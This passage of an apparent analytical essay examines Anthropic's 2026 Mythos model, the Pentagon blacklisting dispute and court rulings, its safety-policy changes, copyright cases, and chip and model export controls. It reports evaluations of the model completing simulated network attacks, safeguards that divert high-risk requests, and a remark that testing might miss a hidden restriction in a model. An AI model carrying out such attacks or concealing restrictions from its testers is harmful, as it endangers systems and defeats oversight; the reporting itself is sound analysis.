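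Anthropic said it withheld Mythos because a public release would be unsafe. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* provided the first good independent evidence on 13 April. Mythos succeeded at 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16.

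These results support Anthropic's claim of a real advance, but only part of its claim of danger. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems. Mythos also failed to complete a second simulation. A newer version later completed both, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

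*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, weighed all the public evidence in June and concluded that the abilities "aren't just 'hype'". It put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months, but the evidence on finding them was much less clear. Publicly recorded serious flaws at 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 level in May, but Project Glasswing had come with up to $100m of free use, and older models might have found as many for the same money. For the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of free software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. O'Reilly's doubts about the zero-day count have held up well, and so has his view that the advance was real.

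*How dangerous is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (Schneier, 2026), a Guardian opinion piece from May, made the clearest case for the other two explanations. Schneier argued that Anthropic was presenting a necessary restriction as a virtue, because Mythos was very expensive to run and the company didn't seem to have the computing capacity for a general release. He wrote that hinting at the model's powers without proving them would also "juice the company's valuation", and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already available to the public, was comparable. Epoch traces that comparison partly to tests of an early version of Mythos, and found that the version Anthropic gave its partners was much better at exploiting flaws.

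Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, two months after the announcement. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes it as Mythos with several layers of safeguards on top. When a request touches a high-risk area such as cybersecurity or biology, Fable blocks the response and in most cases passes the request to an older, weaker model. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said the company released the model then because it was more confident in those safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

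The release is consistent with Anthropic having withheld Mythos because of the danger and then found a way to reduce it, but also with the company having been short of computers in April and having more by June. The prices are slight evidence for the first explanation. Anthropic charged the same for Fable 5 as for Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards that it still reserved for vetted partners. The two probably cost about as much to run, so a shortage of computers doesn't easily explain why the public could have one and not the other. Schneier could still be right about April, since Anthropic could have had two good reasons for withholding Mythos and announced the more flattering one.

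Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September, although similar American organisations had access. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. The decision is hard to interpret, because a company worried about danger should want more testing, and so should one seeking publicity, since the institute's April results had been Mythos's best advertisement. The report prompted fears of protectionism among American developers, and it followed a US order in June that had interrupted foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. British readers lost an independent check on one model, but the institute was testing Anthropic's models before release again by the time of Mythos 5.2.

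### What a commercial motive can show

Anthropic stood to gain from the announcement. About eight weeks later, and just over a week before it released Fable 5, it filed confidentially for a stock market listing. But a motive for making a claim doesn't show that the claim is false.

The motive does make the claim alone weaker evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic would call a model too dangerous to release 90% of the time if that were true, and 60% of the time if it weren't, because the announcement helps sales either way. Someone who thought the claim as likely to be true as false should then be only 60% confident in it after hearing the announcement. The accusation of marketing is a reason to discount Anthropic's word, but not the institute's evaluation, which doesn't rely on the company's word. Schneier accepted both points, and after describing the company's motives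 he wrote that "the truth is scary". In *Anthropic's Mythos AI heralds a new era of cybersecurity warfare*, published in the Observer, Naughton (2026) asked whether the company was being responsible or inflating hype, and answered "probably a bit of both".

Reported valuations of Anthropic rose from about $180bn in December 2025 to about $350bn early in 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic could raise $100bn, ten times Europe's largest listing in decades* that by August some of the company's backers were modelling a valuation of at least $2tn, though the company said it had set no target. In November it sold its shares at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). At that price, the company was worth about eight times its reported valuation in December 2025.

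Mythos may have contributed to the rise in Anthropic's revenue, but the rise can be explained without it. Revenue soared in the first half of 2026, and for most of that time the public could not yet use a Mythos-class model.

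## The Pentagon dispute, regulation and chip exports

In February 2026 Anthropic risked losing business by refusing to let the US military use Claude for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that presses contractors to stop using a company's products. Nick Robins-Early covered the dispute for the Guardian, and in a March explainer he asked whether Anthropic's conduct matches its principles. The most detailed record of events is the later *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic, but most of the facts she set out were undisputed.

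### From contract to blacklist

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200m, which news reports often call a "$200m contract" without saying that the figure is a maximum. Anthropic already gave the military more freedom than its commercial customers, including permission to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. But it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human input.

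That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. It argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. Better models could remove the weapons objection but would strengthen the surveillance one.

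On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential to national security, and obtain Claude without Anthropic's restrictions.

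Amodei (2026) answered on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He opened with his belief in using AI to defend democracies and noted that Anthropic had been the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks. But he said the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

At 3:47pm on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using technology from Anthropic, which he called a "radical left, woke company". A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that nobody doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

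The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was much narrower. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, so most customers were unaffected. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in a memo, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

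The agreement was worth at most $100m a year, about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the first half of 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the company presented evidence that the blacklist could lead to cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Anthropic had been told of that danger before it refused, so the refusal is hard to explain as cheap advertising, even though it later won the company sympathy.

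### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal that Friday. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the contract lets the Pentagon use its models "for all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic had rejected. But OpenAI claimed to have the same limits on surveillance and weapons as Anthropic. It planned to enforce them by running the models only in the cloud, not on devices in the field, and behind its own safety software. It also argued that its protections went further than Anthropic's, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*.

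On paper, this arrangement gives OpenAI more power to interfere than Anthropic had. OpenAI operates and updates the filters around its models. Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts, and Lin found it undisputed that the company couldn't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. If the Pentagon had been worried mainly about a supplier's technical control, it would have had more reason to object to OpenAI's terms than to Anthropic's.

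Critics doubted that the deal protected Americans from surveillance. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim "misleading at best". The contract forbade "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as defined by existing laws. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon's bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* noted that those laws had not stopped the government from collecting millions of people's phone records before Edward Snowden's disclosures.

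Altman soon admitted that the deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and promised explicit limits on domestic surveillance and on use by intelligence agencies. Although the Guardian has an agreement with OpenAI, it printed the case against the company. Its report on the amendment, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Amends Pentagon Deal As Sam Altman Admits It Looks 'Sloppy'*, described a "delete ChatGPT" campaign and said OpenAI had made its deal "almost immediately" after the Pentagon dropped Anthropic.

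A leaked memo from Amodei to his staff suggests that the final disagreement was narrow. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as safety theater*, he wrote that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted one phrase, about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". Companies legally sell bulk data on people's movements and purchases, which AI could turn into profiles of millions of Americans. Amodei found the request "very suspicious". If his account is right, the talks broke down over surveillance more than autonomous weapons. But this is only Amodei's side, written just after the break, in a memo that also accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying.

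### Whether a supplier should set limits

The Pentagon argues that elected governments decide what the military may do, and that a supplier who adds conditions gains a veto nobody voted to give it. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company for an exception to one of its limits. Having to make such a call during a battle could lead to deaths. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported the government's related fear that Anthropic might cut off its service because of its "ideological" views.

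Amodei replied that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The Pentagon disputed this, citing an executive's questions about Claude's use in an operation that media reports identified as the 3 January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that Anthropic did not object to that use.

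The argument about democratic control is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. The argument is a weaker reason to tell unrelated businesses to stop dealing with Anthropic, because a customer can refuse a contract that openly states the supplier's restrictions.

Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, said in the Guardian's coverage that Anthropic does not oppose military use as such, and the terms it accepted support this. Sarah Kreps, who studies technology and security at Cornell University, doubted the company's view of risk. Her doubt has some basis, since Anthropic accepted intelligence analysis and cyber attacks, where a model's mistakes can also get people killed. Anthropic would answer that a person can still catch an error before anyone fires, but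 a hurried officer may simply approve what the model recommends.

The law professor Ashley Deeks describes military AI as a "double black box" because people can't easily see how an AI system reaches its conclusions, and official secrecy hides how the government uses it. Both sides of the dispute have a weakness here. The public can't check whether a secret use is lawful, and Anthropic couldn't reliably check whether the Pentagon kept to the contract, because it had no direct view of what the Pentagon did with Claude.

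### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. It won one case and lost the other. On 27 August Lin struck down the designation under the older law, along with the wider boycott. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quoted her conclusion that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September.

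The wording of the laws explains much of the difference. The law Lin considered covers the risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage" a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. She found that this did not describe a company arguing openly about contract terms. The appeals court applied a 2018 law, which it read as covering the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

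The judges also disagreed about Anthropic's technical control over Claude. Lin emphasised that a deployed model doesn't change and that the Pentagon tests each new one before using it. The majority replied that the military can't rely forever on models "trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes every new version through training. Both are right about how the technology works, but Claude's safety evaluations give some reason to doubt that testing a new version would always reveal a hidden restriction.

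Lin and the appeals court disagreed about the government's motive, and the difference between the two laws doesn't explain why. Lin found that the government was retaliating for Anthropic's criticism, citing the government's own words and its continued interest in working with the company on Mythos. The appeals court found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or be called a national security threat.

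Both rulings can operate at once, because Lin's order did not affect the separate designation under the 2018 law. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* nonetheless presented Michael's September declaration that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" as a contradiction of Lin. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings favouring the executive.

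### The contradictions in the Guardian's explainer

The March explainer argued that the dispute exposed contradictions in a company known for caution. It contrasted Anthropic's safety mission with its work for the military and with Palantir, a data company with many defence and intelligence contracts. The contrast is real, but Anthropic never hid it. Amodei has long argued that democracies need powerful AI to defend themselves against autocracies. Many readers reject that argument, but they can do so without concluding that he broke a promise by acting on it.

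The safety pledge is a better example. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The policy came two years after the company was founded, so calling it a founding pledge is not strictly accurate. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause even if rivals did not. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises regular risk reports, public safety goals, and a delay if it believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

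The explainer was right that competition drove the change. Kaplan told Time magazine that commitments by one company made little sense if its competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic gave other reasons, including that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had done less than it had hoped. These are fair reasons, but the pledge was valuable because it was supposed to hold even when keeping it became difficult. The new version took effect on the day Amodei met Hegseth, but this is weak evidence that Anthropic was giving way to the Pentagon, since the pledge concerned dangerous models and not military contracts.

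The charge about secret book scanning is also well supported, though it is easy to confuse with a separate one about piracy. Court records in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by authors, show that Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. According to an internal document that became public in early 2026, the company didn't want people to know about the project. That secrecy fits poorly with its promises of transparency, but in June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could lawfully scan books it had bought and train Claude on them.

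Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. But Alsup held that keeping these as a permanent library was not fair use, the exception that allows some copying without permission. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn to settle claims over the pirated books, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works. The piracy matters more than the scanning in judging the company's character, because a company that asks to be trusted with dangerous technology had taken books it could have bought, and later did buy in bulk.

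### Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said hurt startups. Regulatory capture means that an industry or company bends the rules to its own advantage. Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, about why AI ought to frighten people.

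Amodei replied a week later that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He noted that the company had backed a Californian safety law whose main duties apply only to AI developers with more than $500m in annual revenue. He also listed areas of agreement with the administration and cited the Pentagon contract as evidence of good relations, but four months later Hegseth called Anthropic's conduct a betrayal.

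Regulation can favour a large company because much of the cost of obeying it is fixed. If a safety law cost every developer $10m a year, that would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's sales, at its revenue in the first half of 2026, but half the sales of a startup with $20m in revenue. A large company also gains if the law demands something it already does, such as publishing a safety policy. A limit on the pace of development could protect whoever is ahead when the limit begins.

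The Californian law exempts startups from its compliance costs, so it is a poor example of the regulatory capture Sacks described. Anthropic could still gain an advantage over other large developers that had prepared less. Amodei's reply also blurred the difference between startups that build products on Claude, which are among Anthropic's customers, and startups that build rival models, which a company seeking regulatory capture would want to burden.

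Evidence that Anthropic might benefit from regulation isn't enough to show that it was aiming for regulatory capture. Internal documents showing that the company judged a proposed law by how much it would burden competitors would be strong evidence. So would a pattern of supporting rules that bind others while opposing equally useful rules that bind Anthropic, but the record on that is mixed. In 2024 the company asked California to weaken an earlier, stricter bill, including its powers to act before any harm occurred, then said the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs. That looks like ordinary lobbying to reduce its own burdens, rather than an attempt to get the heaviest rules it could survive.

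### Chips for China, then controls on Claude

Amodei has also asked the government to restrict other companies' sales. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that the United States should not sell advanced chips, chip-making equipment or datacentres to China's government. He writes that chips are the main bottleneck in building powerful AI and that China is several years behind in producing the best ones in quantity. He expects the race to get powerful AI first to be decided in those years. He compares such sales to giving North Korea nuclear weapons and boasting that an American firm made the casings.

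Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in question, argues that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and that a ban pushes them to build their own. Amodei's answer depends on when he expects powerful AI to arrive. If it arrives within a few years, delaying China by that long could be decisive, but if it takes twenty, China will probably have caught up in chips, and the ban may mainly have sped that up.

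His position suits Anthropic, since Chinese developers offer cheap competitors to Claude, but it also has financial costs. Two months before the essay appeared, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10bn in Anthropic. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by Chinese interests, wherever they operated, saying that Chinese law could force them to share data or help the intelligence services. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The Guardian seems to have published few articles devoted to Amodei's case on chips or to the customer ban, so its readers have less evidence of whether he accepts losses for his views.

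In June 2026, within three weeks of Fable 5's public release, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, interrupting foreign access to both models. The same government had called the company a risk to its military in March, but was now treating Anthropic's models as too important to share freely with other countries.

Amodei's argument about chips applies only partly to this case. Once a chip is sold abroad, its new owner can run anything on it for years. But a customer using Claude over the internet never receives the model, and Anthropic can refuse a request or close an account. His reasoning would support strict protection against model theft, and it fits Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers. It gives much less support to cutting off users in allied countries, who had started to rely on Mythos to find flaws in their software.

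The Guardian's most visible response was Schneier's opinion piece on the "Fable" saga. He wrote that Pandora's box is already open, and if he is right, such an order can't achieve much. The paper's April editorial had objected to a private company deciding who got access to Mythos. In June a government made a similar decision, and people outside the United States had no more say in it than in the company's.
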